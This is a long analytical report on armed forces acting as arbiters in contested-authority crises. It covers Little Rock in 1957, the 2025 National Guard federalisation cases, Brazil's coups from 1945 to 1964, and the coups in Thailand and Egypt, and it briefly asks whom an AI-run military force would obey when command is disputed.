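# Armed forces as arbiters of civilian crises, and whom an AI force obeys when authority is contested

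## How command of an armed force comes to be contested

Armed forces sometimes settle who governs a country without taking power themselves. A president and a parliament reach deadlock, or two candidates each take the oath of office, and both sides turn to the generals. Whichever side the troops obey, or decline to obstruct, tends to end up in power. A force that settles such a dispute, by acting or by not acting, is an arbiter. In some countries soldiers did this so regularly that politicians planned around it, an arrangement the political scientist Alfred Stepan named the moderator pattern. Armies are now handing more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), so somebody will have to decide whom an AI-run unit obeys when two people claim the right to command it.

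### Civilian control and the chain of command

Civilian control is the principle that people in political office, not military officers, decide when the armed forces act and for what purpose. The chain of command puts this into practice. Each soldier answers to one immediate superior, who answers to another, and so on up to a civilian at the top, who in the United States is the president. If two superiors give a soldier conflicting orders, their nearest common superior decides which to follow. This remedy fails when two people claim to be president, because the chain of command has nobody above the president.

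Scholars often treat civilian control as a principal-agent problem, in which a civilian principal has to get a military agent to do its bidding even though the agent has the weapons and most of the expertise. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer writes that the principal has to prevent the military from acting on its own initiative, trading on its public esteem at the expense of civil government, or serving its leaders' ambitions. Maurer focuses on the reverse problem, a president whose order looks lawful on its face but gives a senior general reason to refuse. In all of these cases, everybody knows who the principal is. When two people or bodies each claim to be entitled to command, an officer cannot simply defer to the civilians, because obeying one claimant means defying the other.

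American service members swear to support and defend the Constitution, and *Loyalty in Crisis*, by Adolph and Lawton, stresses that the oath names no individual, not even the president. The oath helps somewhat against a president who breaks the law. It helps less when rival claimants both cite the Constitution, because officers then have to interpret it, and American law has given them little licence to do so. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), which concerned a militiaman who had ignored a call-up in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court denied subordinates any right to review the president's decision. The case did not involve a disputed presidency, however, since nobody in it doubted that James Madison had been president.

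### Legality, legitimacy, control and recognition

A person can be in charge in at least four senses. They have legality if their claim to rule conforms to the law in force, and legitimacy if they are rightfully entitled to rule. A legally correct claim may lack legitimacy, and an irregular one may have it. They have effective control if they actually command territory, institutions and forces, and foreign recognition if other governments treat them as the head of the state. Usually one person has all four.

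In Haiti in October 1991, different men held the formal title of president, control of the army and the electoral mandate. Jean-Bertrand Aristide had won the presidency the previous December with about two thirds of the vote, and soldiers under General Raoul Cédras had just driven him into exile. With armed soldiers in the building, the legislature then used the constitution's article on vacancies to name a supreme court judge, Joseph Nérette, as provisional president. Nérette now had the formal title, though the vote at gunpoint made it weak, while Cédras controlled the army and Aristide, abroad, kept the electoral mandate and the recognition of the United Nations. A Haitian lieutenant instructed to "obey the government" could not have worked out from that instruction which of them to obey.

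Haiti was a coup because soldiers took power, even though they installed a judge as president. In arbitration, soldiers decide which civilians hold power, and those civilians then actually govern. The Philippines came close to pure arbitration in January 2001. After President Joseph Estrada's impeachment trial collapsed and crowds filled Manila, the chief of the armed forces, Angelo Reyes, withdrew the military's support. The vice-president, Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, took the oath the next day, and the Supreme Court later upheld her claim to the presidency on the ground that Estrada had resigned. No junta formed, but Reyes became Arroyo's defence secretary within months, which blurs the distinction between arbitration and a coup. An army can also arbitrate without sending troops onto the streets, by staying in barracks when one side needs it to intervene.

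### Four kinds of contested authority

Authority is contested when two or more claimants, each with an arguable legal claim, give a force incompatible orders. This can happen after a disputed election, when officials certify a winner, the other candidate alleges fraud or miscounting, and the incumbent's term ends on a fixed date whether or not the dispute is resolved.

Two people can also hold the same office under different rules. Rhode Island had two governors in May 1842: Samuel King, under the old colonial charter, and Thomas Dorr, under a constitution that reformers had drafted and ratified without the charter government's consent. King asked President John Tyler for military help, and Tyler in effect decided that King was governor by promising it if an insurrection broke out. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court declined to say which government was lawful, holding that the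 choice belonged to Congress and the president.

Command can also be contested when a leader dies, disappears or falls ill and it is unclear whether power has passed, or to whom. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, the Constitution did not make clear whether a vice-president then became president or only acted as one. His vice-president, John Tyler, took the full title over objections. No military order depended on the answer, but one could in a nuclear crisis.

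Finally, different branches or levels of government can give conflicting orders even when everybody agrees who holds each office. A governor and a president, for example, may both claim command of the same soldiers. Each order may be lawful on its face, though a court may later find that one was not. This can happen with the US National Guard, a part-time force organised by state. Governors command it, but presidents can "federalise" it, or take its units into federal service, as WBHM's *An appeals court backs Trump's control of the California National Guard* explains.

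### Little Rock, 1957

The best-known case began in Little Rock, Arkansas, where a federal court had ordered the desegregation of Central High School and nine Black students had enrolled. On 2 September 1957, the night before term, Governor Orval Faubus announced that he had called out the Arkansas National Guard, saying it would protect people and property from violence. Two days later the guardsmen turned the students away, and that evening Faubus revealed that he had ordered them to do so. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 10730*, President Dwight Eisenhower met Faubus and suggested leaving the Guard at the school with new instructions to keep the peace and let the students in. That would have reversed the soldiers' task without changing their commander. Faubus withdrew the Guard instead, and a riot broke out when the students entered the school a few days later.

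On 23 September, Eisenhower issued a proclamation ordering those obstructing the court to disperse. When they did not, he issued an executive order dated 24 September directing the secretary of defense to call Arkansas Guard units into federal service "for an indefinite period" and use them to enforce the court's orders. He also sent about 1,000 paratroopers of the 101st Airborne Division. He federalized the entire Arkansas Guard, according to RallyPoint's *Arkansas National Guard and the integration of Central High School*, and its members began assembling at their home stations overnight.

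The same soldiers who had barred nine teenagers from a school on 4 September had orders, twenty days later, to see them safely into it. Legally, each guardsman had one commander at every moment. Federal statute let President Eisenhower take command, and once he did, Governor Faubus had no military authority over them. The transfer succeeded because the officers and men accepted it and Faubus did not tell them to refuse. Eisenhower also had regular troops on the spot who had never answered to the governor, so refusal was unlikely to succeed.

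### The National Guard disputes of 2025

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Donald Trump federalised part of the California National Guard over the objections of Governor Gavin Newsom. WBHM reported that no president had overridden a governor in this way since Lyndon Johnson did so in Alabama in 1965. Trump used section 12406 of Title 10 of the US Code, rather than the statutes Eisenhower had relied on, which belong to what is now called the Insurrection Act. The Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) summarises section 12406 as requiring an actual or threatened invasion, an actual or threatened rebellion, or a president who is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

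California sued, and a series of interim rulings then determined who had the right to command its Guard. Most of the dates below come from the *Backgrounder* by States United, an advocacy group that supported the challengers. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control* covers the events of 12 June.

| Date (2025) | Decision | Commander of the federalised California troops |
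|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Trump calls up at least 2,000 guardsmen | President |
| 12 June | A district judge, Charles Breyer, orders their return to the governor; the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocks the order the same day | President |
| 19 June | A Ninth Circuit panel lets federal control continue during the appeal | President |
| 10 December | Breyer again orders their return, with a delay for appeal | President |
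| 12 December | The Ninth Circuit leaves the troops in federal service but not on the streets of Los Angeles | President, who may not deploy them there |
| 31 December | The Ninth Circuit lifts its own order | Governor |

Breyer's December ruling concerned the later extensions of the call-up. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* reports that he found Los Angeles had long been calm by then, and that only about 300 of the original 4,000 troops remained in federal service.

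Similar disputes began in Oregon and Illinois that autumn. The administration gave Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon twelve hours to mobilise her Guard and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois two hours. Both declined, and the president federalised troops in both states. When a judge blocked the use of Oregon's Guard in Portland, the administration sent for federalised Guard troops from California and Texas instead, and the judge then barred every state's Guard from deploying in Oregon. For weeks, appeals courts in both cases allowed the president to keep the state's soldiers in federal service but not to deploy them.

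In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, six Supreme Court justices concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. Five of them reasoned that because the president must be unable to enforce the law with the army before calling on the Guard, the statute probably applies only where the army could lawfully enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the army from doing so without express authority, and the government had not identified any. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the sixth, agreed with the result only because Trump had not yet made the finding the statute requires. He worried that, on the majority's reading, the president presumably could not call up the Guard under this section even to deal with a mob at a Philadelphia courthouse when no regular troops were near enough to help. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that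 the winning argument was one Illinois had given up in the lower courts.

Alito's complaint matters here because an officer who read the statute in June 2025, honestly trying to work out who was entitled to command, would hardly have reached the answer that six Supreme Court justices gave in December. Until the Court asked for extra briefs, both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian law enforcement. Only one judge in the three states, April Perry in Chicago, had read the words differently, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*.

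Even that answer was provisional, because the Court ruled only on what was "likely" at a preliminary stage and expressly left open whether judges may review the president's findings at all. The administration dropped its Oregon appeal, according to Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026), and control of the Oregon Guard returned to the state in January 2026. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the original Los Angeles call-up until 23 October 2026, sixteen months after it happened, when a split panel held it likely illegal. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the troops had gone home long before, but that it gives presidents only limited deference and defines "rebellion" narrowly. The court said the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles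 was not even "a colorable assessment" (a legally plausible one), as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (California governor's office, 2026).

Other deployments continued because they did not set a governor against the president. Republican governors supported the Guard missions in Memphis and New Orleans, so the soldiers could stay under state control, as Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) explains. In Washington, D.C., the local Guard already answers to the president, and the dispute is over what he may use it for. A judge found that deployment illegal in November 2025, but an appeals court paused the ruling. The troops were still on patrol when the appeal came up for argument in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital*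 (2026).

No guardsman in 2025 had to choose between rival commanders. The governors and the president took their dispute to the same courts, and the troops moved or stopped as the orders came down. These cases show how uncertain the law of command can be, but they offer little evidence of what soldiers do when the claimants do not accept a common authority to settle the dispute.

### What an AI force would be

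In this report, an AI force means armed units, or the command systems directing them, in which AI carries out decisions that soldiers and officers used to carry out. No country is known to have one. Armed forces use AI to pick out objects in imagery, sort intelligence, suggest targets, and steer drones through the last stretch of flight when jamming has cut off the operator. Some naval guns can fire at incoming missiles without a fresh human order. Governments have begun to write rules for such systems, including a US memorandum on military AI. But people still decide whether a unit deploys and on whose behalf, and disputes over command are about that decision.

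When Eisenhower took command of the Arkansas National Guard during the Little Rock crisis, his order depended on thousands of people, each of whom had to hear of it, believe it and report for duty, and any of whom could have stayed at home. In an AI force, the same transfer might require only a change to the list of people whose orders the system accepts. This is an inference from how computer systems handle permissions, since no force has yet changed hands in this way.

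## The army as moderator in Brazil, 1945 to 1964

American courts settled the Guard disputes of 2025 before any soldier had to pick a side. In Brazil, officers used troops, or the threat of troops, five times between 1945 and 1964 to decide who would be president. They let someone else govern within days the first four times, but kept power for 21 years after the fifth, in 1964.

### The emperor's power and its heirs

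Brazil's first constitution, which Emperor Pedro I imposed in 1824, added a fourth branch of government and gave it to the emperor alone. According to Wanzenried's *The expanded national security doctrine of the Brazilian military* (1974), this "moderating power" let him choose senators from lists, dismiss ministers at will, suspend judges, and dissolve the elected chamber when he thought the salvation of the state required it. Another article of the constitution declared him inviolable and sacred, so nobody could hold him to account for how he used these powers.

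The idea of a moderating power came from the French writer Benjamin Constant, who wanted a neutral figure to keep the peace among the other branches and insisted that this figure must not also run the government. Continentino and Figueiredo point out in *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (2026) that the Brazilian version dropped that condition. The emperor also headed the executive, so he arbitrated disputes to which he was a party. Frei Caneca, a Carmelite friar who opposed the emperor, called the moderating power the master key of the nation's oppression.

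The army overthrew the monarchy in 1889, and the republic's constitution of 1891 left out the emperor's moderating power. Many Brazilians came to think that the army had inherited it anyway. The sociologist Gilberto Freyre, whom Wanzenried quotes, wrote that the army had acted as "a substitute for the crown". Officers made the same claim in the country's leading military journal. Magalhães (2002), in *Civil-Military Relations in Brazil and the Coup of 1945*, read 30 of the journal's articles on soldiers and civilian authority, published between 1942 and 1945. Several contributors described the armed forces as the "ultimate arbiter" of political conflicts and claimed the moderating power for them by name. Ten argued for staying out of politics, seven of them in 1942 or 1943, but by the end of the war most contributors wanted a large political role.

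Officers could partly justify intervening by the wording of the constitution. The 1891 text required the armed forces to obey the president "within the limits of the law", which an officer could read as permission to judge an order before carrying it out. The dictator Getúlio Vargas had the phrase removed in 1937, but it returned in the 1946 constitution, which was in force for four of the five crises.

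### Stepan's model

Stepan (1971), in *The Military in Politics*, argued that military intervention in Brazil was a regular part of the political system, with rules that civilians and officers both understood, whereas most theorists of the time treated a coup as a breakdown of civilian control. Mello (2020), in *Relações civis-militares no Brasil*, sets out the conditions for this kind of intervention. Political institutions are weak and the groups competing for power are strong, so every faction courts the officers to strengthen itself, and the officers become political in turn. Civilians accept that the military may remove a president in some crises, but not that it may direct change itself. Both sides expect the officers to pass power quickly to another group of civilians, because both would consider a long period of military rule illegitimate.

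The officers had the guns and could have stayed in power. In Stepan's account, they did not because they believed that parliamentary politics was legitimate and could be made to work, and that they would govern less well than civilians. The arrangement therefore depended on these beliefs, and no law or institution would have stopped the officers if they had changed their minds.

Stepan used newspaper editorials and interviews with politicians and officers to find out what civilians wanted in each crisis. According to Magalhães, Stepan's central finding was that military interventions succeeded when civilians were united in calling for them and failed when civilians were divided.

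### Vargas removed twice, 1945 and 1954

Vargas had taken power in 1930 with army support and had ruled as a dictator since 1937. In 1945 he promised a presidential election for December. His opponents suspected that he would cancel it, as he had the previous one, and they asked the army to guarantee the vote. In the editorials Stepan collected, newspapers called this the military's obligation but did not ask it to remove the president. Meanwhile, workers held large rallies to keep Vargas in office.

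Vargas still had friends in the high command, but Brazilian troops had just returned from fighting fascism in Italy, and many of them saw little reason to serve a dictatorship at home. When one returning regiment paraded through Rio de Janeiro, then the capital, the government put the local garrison on alert in case the veterans marched on the palace. The balance of support shifted against Vargas in October, when he changed the election rules and then named his brother as the capital's police chief. On 29 October General Eurico Dutra told him that the army would remove him unless he withdrew the appointment. Vargas refused, thinking the threat was a bluff, but the war minister, Pedro Góes Monteiro, had already nearly cut off the palace.

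José Linhares, the head of the Supreme Court, governed for three months and held the election on time. Dutra, who had delivered the ultimatum, won. His main opponent was an air force brigadier.

Magalhães argues that the officers acted for what they took to be the national interest, since the army already had a large budget and great public prestige and stood to gain little. Part of the evidence is the later testimony of the men who carried out the coup, who had every reason to describe it that way. One of them, Góes Monteiro, also insisted that the army command, not the civilian opposition, had removed Vargas, which fits poorly with the idea of the army as an invited arbiter.

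Vargas won the presidency back at the polls in 1950. On 5 August 1954 a gunman trying to kill Carlos Lacerda, a journalist and the president's fiercest critic, shot dead an air force major who was protecting Lacerda. Air force investigators traced the crime to the head of Vargas's bodyguard. Lacerda and the main opposition party, the UDN, called for Vargas to resign. Air force commanders made the same demand, followed by the admirals and then a group of army generals, who signed a manifesto. The war minister stayed loyal but told the cabinet that resisting would mean bloodshed. Early on 24 August Vargas agreed to take leave. When he learned that the generals would not let him return to office, he shot himself.

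Vice-president João Café Filho took over, as the constitution provided. No unit had fought another, and the army had barely moved. But Vargas's death turned huge crowds against the people who had pushed him out. In October 1955 his old coalition won the next election, with Juscelino Kubitschek as president and João Goulart, Vargas's former labour minister, as vice-president.

### General Lott's countercoup, November 1955

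Kubitschek had won with about 36 per cent of the vote. The constitution did not require a majority, but UDN politicians argued that he should not take office without one, and some of them looked to the armed forces to stop him.

On 1 November, Colonel Jurandir Mamede spoke at a general's funeral against letting the election winners take office. The war minister, General Henrique Teixeira Lott, stood beside him. Lott had a reputation for keeping out of politics, and he wanted to punish Mamede for indiscipline. He could not do so directly because Mamede was attached to the war college, which was outside the minister's authority (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Lott took the matter to President Café Filho, who then stepped aside with a heart attack. Correio Braziliense calls the illness feigned, but that is far from established. There was no vice-president, so the presidency passed to Carlos Luz,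 the president of the Chamber of Deputies.

Luz ruled against Lott on 10 November. Lott resigned, and Luz chose as his replacement one of the officers Time's *The Preventive Revolution* called *golpistas*, supporters of a coup. That night Lott telephoned commanders he trusted, and by morning their troops controlled Rio. He also moved units in three other states and contacted politicians from Kubitschek's and Goulart's parties, according to Brasil de Fato. Parts of the navy and air force declared their support for Luz. He sailed on the cruiser *Tamandaré* with Lacerda, Colonel Mamede and a sympathetic admiral, and they hoped to set up a rival government in São Paulo. The army commanders in Rio and São Paulo joined forces to stop them, and the navy and air force gave in the next day.

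Congress then gave the army's action a legal basis. The Chamber voted 185 to 72 and the Senate 43 to 8 to remove Luz, according to the encyclopedia article *Impeachment of Carlos Luz*. Time reported that Congress removed him on the technical ground that he was at sea and so unable to serve. Nereu Ramos of the Senate, next in line, became acting president and promptly reappointed Lott as war minister.

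Ten days later Café Filho announced that he was well and wanted to resume the presidency. Congress barred him too. He went to the Supreme Court, which suspended the case on 14 December without ruling on its merits. Seabra (2017) argues that this helped decisively to keep Ramos in office until the handover. Soldiers would in any case have had to enforce a ruling for Café Filho, and they were following Lott. Brazil remained under a state of siege, with some constitutional guarantees suspended, until Kubitschek took office on 31 January 1956.

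Lott's officers called their operation a movement of return to the constitutional framework in force, but it is hard to find the constitutional provision they were following. Luz was the lawful acting president. Up to the night of 10 November he had declined to discipline a colonel and had replaced a minister, both within a president's powers. Lott, an outgoing minister, had no power to depose him. He acted because he predicted that Luz and his allies would use the next eleven weeks to keep the elected president out. Luz's companions on the *Tamandaré* suggest that the prediction was sound, but nobody can check it, because Lott removed Luz before he could show whether it was right.

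In the terms used earlier, Luz had legality, Kubitschek had the stronger claim to legitimacy but not yet the office, and Lott had effective control and used it for Kubitschek. Brazilian historians have mostly judged Lott favorably. *O 11 de Novembro de 1955* (Carloni, 2009) describes a countercoup that was meant to preserve legality but also sharpened the political quarrels inside the armed forces. An officer who obeyed the lawful acting president that night would probably have helped cancel an election. But a general who wrongly believed that a president was about to betray the constitution could have given Lott's reasons for marching on the capital.

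### The veto of 1961 and the coup of 1964

President Jânio Quadros resigned without warning on 25 August 1961, while Vice-President Goulart was on an official visit to China. The three military ministers announced that Goulart, whom they thought too close to communists and trade unions, must not return to take office. Six years earlier the war minister, Odílio Denys, had commanded troops in Rio for Lott so that the winners of an election, including Goulart, could take office.

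This time Goulart's supporters also appealed to the army. Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul and Goulart's brother-in-law, took over radio stations and called on soldiers and civilians to defend the constitution. The ministry ordered the Third Army, the large force based in the south, to suppress him. Its commander, General José Machado Lopes, refused and declared his support for Goulart's succession. Two parts of the army prepared to fight each other, and both claimed to be protecting the country.

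Congress refused to disqualify Goulart but compromised with the military ministers. On 2 September it amended the constitution to create a parliamentary system, which moved most executive power to a prime minister. Goulart took office as president on 7 September, but with little authority. He regained his powers through a referendum in January 1963.

By March 1964 inflation was high, Congress was blocking Goulart's land reform and other measures, and the left and the right each suspected the other of planning a coup. The governors of Minas Gerais, São Paulo and Guanabara (the city of Rio) wanted the army to act. So did much of the press, business groups, and the middle-class crowds that marched against communism. The United States encouraged the plotters. Many officers had hesitated until Goulart appeared to side with men who defied them. In late March he let mutinous sailors go unpunished,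 and a few days later he spoke to a meeting of sergeants. On 31 March General Olímpio Mourão Filho set out for Rio with troops from Minas Gerais. Units sent to stop him changed sides, and the commander in São Paulo, a friend of Goulart's, joined the revolt after the president refused to break with his allies on the left.

In the early hours of 2 April the president of the Senate declared the presidency vacant, although Goulart was still in Brazil. The grounds were no better than those Congress had used against Luz in 1955, but that move had seated an elected president rather than removing one. The head of the Chamber became acting president, but the three service chiefs held power. On 9 April they issued an "institutional act" that let them strip politicians of their seats and political rights, and two days later a purged Congress elected General Humberto Castelo Branco president.

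Under the old rules, Castelo Branco should have handed over to civilians within months. Stepan argues that the officers stayed because they no longer held the beliefs that had made them give power back. Between 1961 and 1964 they came to fear for the military as an institution, since a president who courted sergeants and sailors might break the chain of command from below. They had also come to think that they could govern. Since 1949 the Escola Superior de Guerra, the war college to which Mamede had belonged, had been teaching officers and selected civilians that national security depended on economic development and internal order. Codato's *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)* summarises Stepan's reading of this doctrine, which is that it set national security above formal democracy. Officers trained this way had a programme for the country and no longer assumed that civilians would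 govern better.

Once in office, the generals found it harder to leave. Wanzenried found that the security policies of the first three military governments widened steadily, until merely failing to support the regime could count as subversion. Each extension alienated more civilians and created new military posts whose holders had an interest in keeping them. Meanwhile, the generals were still promising in major speeches to restore civilian politics.

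Cohen (2011), in *Democracy from Above*, instead emphasises the polarisation of the democracy that the coup destroyed, arguing that democracies handed down by elites are prone to radicalise. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since polarisation can explain why so many civilians wanted Goulart gone, and Stepan's argument can explain why the officers then stayed in power.

### Arbitration or blackmail

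The best-known attack on the moderator model came from the philosopher João Quartim de Moraes, in an essay whose title calls the military's moderating power a myth. He objected first to the analogy between the army and the emperor, because the emperor was one man and an army is a large organisation whose members disagree. According to Codato's *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (II)*, Quartim also held that civilian groups allied with military factions to defeat particular opponents, and that calling the result "moderation" hid who had won and lost. Codato himself calls the relationship *chantagem* (blackmail). On this view, civilians seldom invited the army to arbitrate, and often accepted its arbitration because the alternative was force.

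The five crises give Quartim a good deal of support. In each, officers tried to remove Vargas or his political heirs from power or keep them out of it. A neutral arbiter should sometimes have ruled against their opponents. Lott's troops did so in 1955, but only to stop other officers. The 1961 settlement also looks much more like blackmail than arbitration, because Congress rewrote the constitution under threat of civil war to satisfy three ministers who had no right to be consulted.

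The historian José Murilo de Carvalho, whom Mello quotes, argues that the armed forces intervened in the name of stability, but each intervention made it harder for democratic habits to take hold, which led to the next crisis. Politicians who expect the generals to step in also have less reason to compromise, a problem the coups in Thailand and Egypt show more fully.

Part of the criticism does not apply to Stepan's model. Codato reports Quartim as saying that the model needs a united military, yet it begins with factions courting officers who are themselves political. Stepan's evidence can also answer the claim that civilians merely submitted. Editorials show that influential people publicly asked for military action before a coup had taken place. Even more important, officers tried to block a president in 1955 and again in 1961, but failed the first time and got only half of what they wanted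 the second. If armed threats had been enough, both attempts should have worked. Politicians, governors and other soldiers resisted, and officers seem to have been reluctant to move without civilian backing.

The editorials cannot show that the country approved. Newspaper owners and their readers came largely from the middle and upper classes, and Magalhães describes Stepan's evidence for 1945 as evidence of what those classes thought. The editorials are not evidence of what the workers who rallied for Vargas that year thought. Five cases are also very few, and the cause could run the other way, since editors may have been bolder in calling for a coup when they could see that the army was united and likely to win. Civilian approval and military unity rose and fell together in these years, so the record does not separate their effects. The safest reading is that officers needed a civilian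 coalition to succeed, but that it could be much smaller than a majority.

### Article 142 and the ruling of 2024

Military rule ended in 1985, and an elected assembly wrote a new constitution. Its Article 142 places the armed forces under the "supreme authority" of the president and charges them with defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, on the initiative of any of those powers, guaranteeing law and order. The military lobbied hard over the wording. Continentino and Figueiredo recount that Ricardo Fiuza, the deputy responsible for the draft, admitted that he had worked with three army colonels and received part of the text ready-made. Part of the definition of the armed forces came word for word from the army's communications office.

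General Euler Bentes Monteiro warned the assembly in 1987 that recognising a right of intervention would put the armed forces above the state. The drafters dropped the old phrase "within the limits of the law" and explained that soldiers were to obey the constitutional powers and not to deliberate on the merits of their orders. Fiuza denied that "law and order" gave the military supremacy, and said that anyone determined to distort a phrase could distort whatever the assembly wrote.

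Some lawyers and politicians later read the article as reviving the moderating power. President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, told his ministers in April 2020 that any of the three branches could call on the armed forces, as OnCuba News' *Tribunal Supremo de Brasil rechaza tesis sobre intervención militar* reports. This interpretation spread among his supporters and was part of the background to the 2022 coup plot. By then, the Democratic Labour Party had asked the Supreme Court to reject this interpretation.

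The court did so unanimously in April 2024. The opinion of the rapporteur, Justice Luiz Fux (2024), holds that the military's mission does not include moderating among the executive, legislature and judiciary. Guaranteeing the constitutional powers means protecting all three from outside threats such as an armed uprising, never defending one against another. The president may send in troops at the request of Congress or the court, but may not use them against either. The armed forces may be used for law and order only against serious and concrete threats to public security, for a limited time, and after the police and other ordinary means have failed.

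One of Fux's arguments repeats an objection Constant made two centuries earlier. A moderator has to be neutral, but the constitution puts the armed forces under the president, who heads one of the branches in dispute. Treating them as a moderating power would therefore place the president above Congress and the courts, much as the emperor had been. But Fux rejected the party's request to confine the military to formal emergencies, which would have invalidated many ordinary deployments, including those for the 2016 Olympics. He also left the president to decide on requests from the other branches, so that the heads of Congress and the court would not become rival commanders.

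OnCuba News calls the decision largely symbolic, and Continentino and Figueiredo note that Brazil's earlier coups went ahead regardless of the constitution. The ruling bars officers from judging between the president and Congress, but it does not resolve Lott's problem of whom to obey when the dispute is over who the president is.

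## Coups presented as the way out of deadlock in Thailand and Egypt

In Thailand in 2006 and 2014, and in Egypt in 2013, generals overthrew elected governments and gave much the same reason each time. They said that the politicians could not agree, the country was sliding towards violence, and only the army could end the crisis. Large crowds had been calling for the army to act. In Stepan's model, officers hand power back to civilians within months, but these generals kept it longer, and two of them went on to govern as civilians.

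### Thailand, 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, became prime minister in 2001 and won a second landslide in 2005. His cheap health care and village loans made him popular in the rural north and north-east. Much of the Bangkok middle class, along with senior officers and people close to the palace, thought he was corrupt and disloyal to the king. In January 2006 his family sold its company to a Singapore state fund for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the gain. Protesters in royal yellow, led by the media owner Sondhi Limthongkul, demanded that the king appoint a new prime minister.

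Thaksin called a snap election for 2 April, and the three main opposition parties boycotted it. His party won 461 of the 500 seats. But unopposed candidates needed votes from a fifth of registered voters, and some fell short. This left 39 seats empty, and it was unclear whether parliament could legally open. In May the Constitutional Court annulled the election, partly because the position of the voting booths had compromised the secret ballot. Officials set a new vote for 15 October and expected it to slip into November.

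On 19 September, while Thaksin was in New York for a United Nations meeting, the army chief, Sonthi Boonyaratglin, sent tanks into Bangkok and took power without firing a shot. The junta said Thaksin had divided the nation, enriched his circle and shown disrespect to the king. In a poll of 2,019 people the next day, 84 per cent supported the coup. A nationwide poll in July had found 49 per cent ready to vote for Thaksin's party. Soon after the coup, the junta told the media to stop publicising polls.

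Thailand was deadlocked and had been without a working parliament for months, largely because the opposition had boycotted an election it expected to lose. The next election was only weeks away. The army had also been preparing for a coup. In July Prem Tinsulanonda, a retired general who headed the king's advisory council, told cadets that governments were like jockeys, who ride the horses but do not own them. The same month Sonthi moved more than a hundred officers thought loyal to Thaksin out of important posts.

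The junta scrapped the constitution and made a retired general prime minister. A tribunal it had set up dissolved Thaksin's party and barred 111 of its politicians from office for five years. In December 2007, fifteen months after the coup, voters elected his allies under a new party name. The yellow shirts returned and occupied Bangkok's airports, the army chief publicly suggested that the government step down, and a court dissolved the new party as well. The opposition then formed a government without an election. Thaksin's supporters, in red shirts, occupied central Bangkok in 2010, and about 90 people died before troops cleared the protesters out. Thaksin's sister Yingluck won the next election, in 2011.

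### Thailand, 2014

Yingluck's party overreached in the autumn of 2013 with an amnesty bill that would have let her brother come home without serving a prison sentence. The Senate rejected it, but by then protesters had filled Bangkok. Their leader, Suthep Thaugsuban, a former deputy prime minister, wanted an unelected "People's Council" to reform politics before another election. Yingluck dissolved the lower house on 9 December and called an election for 2 February.

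The main opposition party boycotted this election too. Suthep's followers stopped candidates from registering and voters from reaching the polls, and disrupted voting in 69 of 375 constituencies. Because of this obstruction, voting did not take place on the same day nationwide, and in March the Constitutional Court annulled the election for that reason. In May the court removed Yingluck from office over the transfer of a security official. By the middle of that month the violence had killed 28 people and injured more than 800.

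The army chief, Prayut Chan-o-cha, told reporters in December that the door to a coup was neither open nor closed. Before dawn on 20 May he declared martial law, using a 1914 act that let a commander do so without asking the cabinet, and said this was not a coup. He then summoned the government, the main parties, both street movements, the Senate and the election commission to an army club and told them to settle their differences. At their second meeting, on 22 May, he asked whether the government would resign. When the justice minister said it would not, Prayut announced that he was taking power, and soldiers detained people in the room.

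Prayut said he had to stop the bloodshed and reform politics. The bloodshed was real, and politics was deadlocked because Thailand had no lower house and only a caretaker cabinet. But Suthep's movement had spent six months producing that situation, and Prayut gave the factions two days to resolve it. He also asked only the government for the concession on which the talks ended. A month later, newspapers reported that Suthep had told dinner guests that he and Prayut had been discussing since 2010 how to root out Thaksin's influence. Prayut denied it. If Suthep was telling the truth, Prayut had been advising one side in the dispute he was arbitrating.

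Thais waited four years and ten months for their next general election, on 24 March 2019. By then a new constitution had given 250 senators chosen by the junta a vote on who became prime minister. Thaksin's allies won 136 seats to 116 for the party backing Prayut, but nearly all the senators supported him, so he stayed in office.

### Egypt, 2013

Egypt's generals had already pushed out one president, Hosni Mubarak, during the mass protests of February 2011. They then ruled the country for sixteen months. In June 2012, two days before the presidential run-off, the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled that the election of the lower house had been unlawful. The generals closed the house and took over its lawmaking powers. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood won the presidency with just under 52 per cent of the vote.

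In November Morsi decreed that no court could overrule him. He then rushed a constitution drafted mainly by Islamists through a referendum in which about a third of the electorate voted. Secular parties united against him as the National Salvation Front. They planned to boycott the parliamentary election due in April 2013, but a court suspended the election.

That spring, activists launched Tamarod ("rebellion"), a petition for an early presidential election. They claimed more than 22 million signatures, a figure nobody has verified. On 23 June General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defence minister, gave politicians a week to reach an understanding. Enormous crowds marched against Morsi on 30 June, and the next day Sisi gave him 48 hours to meet the people's demands. Morsi offered a coalition government but would not resign. On 3 July Sisi removed him, suspended the constitution and named the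 head of the constitutional court interim president. The country's senior Muslim and Coptic clerics and the opposition leader Mohamed ElBaradei appeared beside him as he announced that the army was answering the people's call.

Morsi did much to cause this crisis, but Egypt's army also contributed more to it than Thailand's army had to the Thai crisis, because the generals had closed the chamber where Morsi's opponents might have resisted him lawfully. After Sisi's ultimatum, those opponents only had to hold out for two more days. In recordings leaked in 2015, senior officers appear to discuss money from the United Arab Emirates for Tamarod. If the recordings are genuine, the army was helping to fund Tamarod's petition, which it then cited as the people's will.

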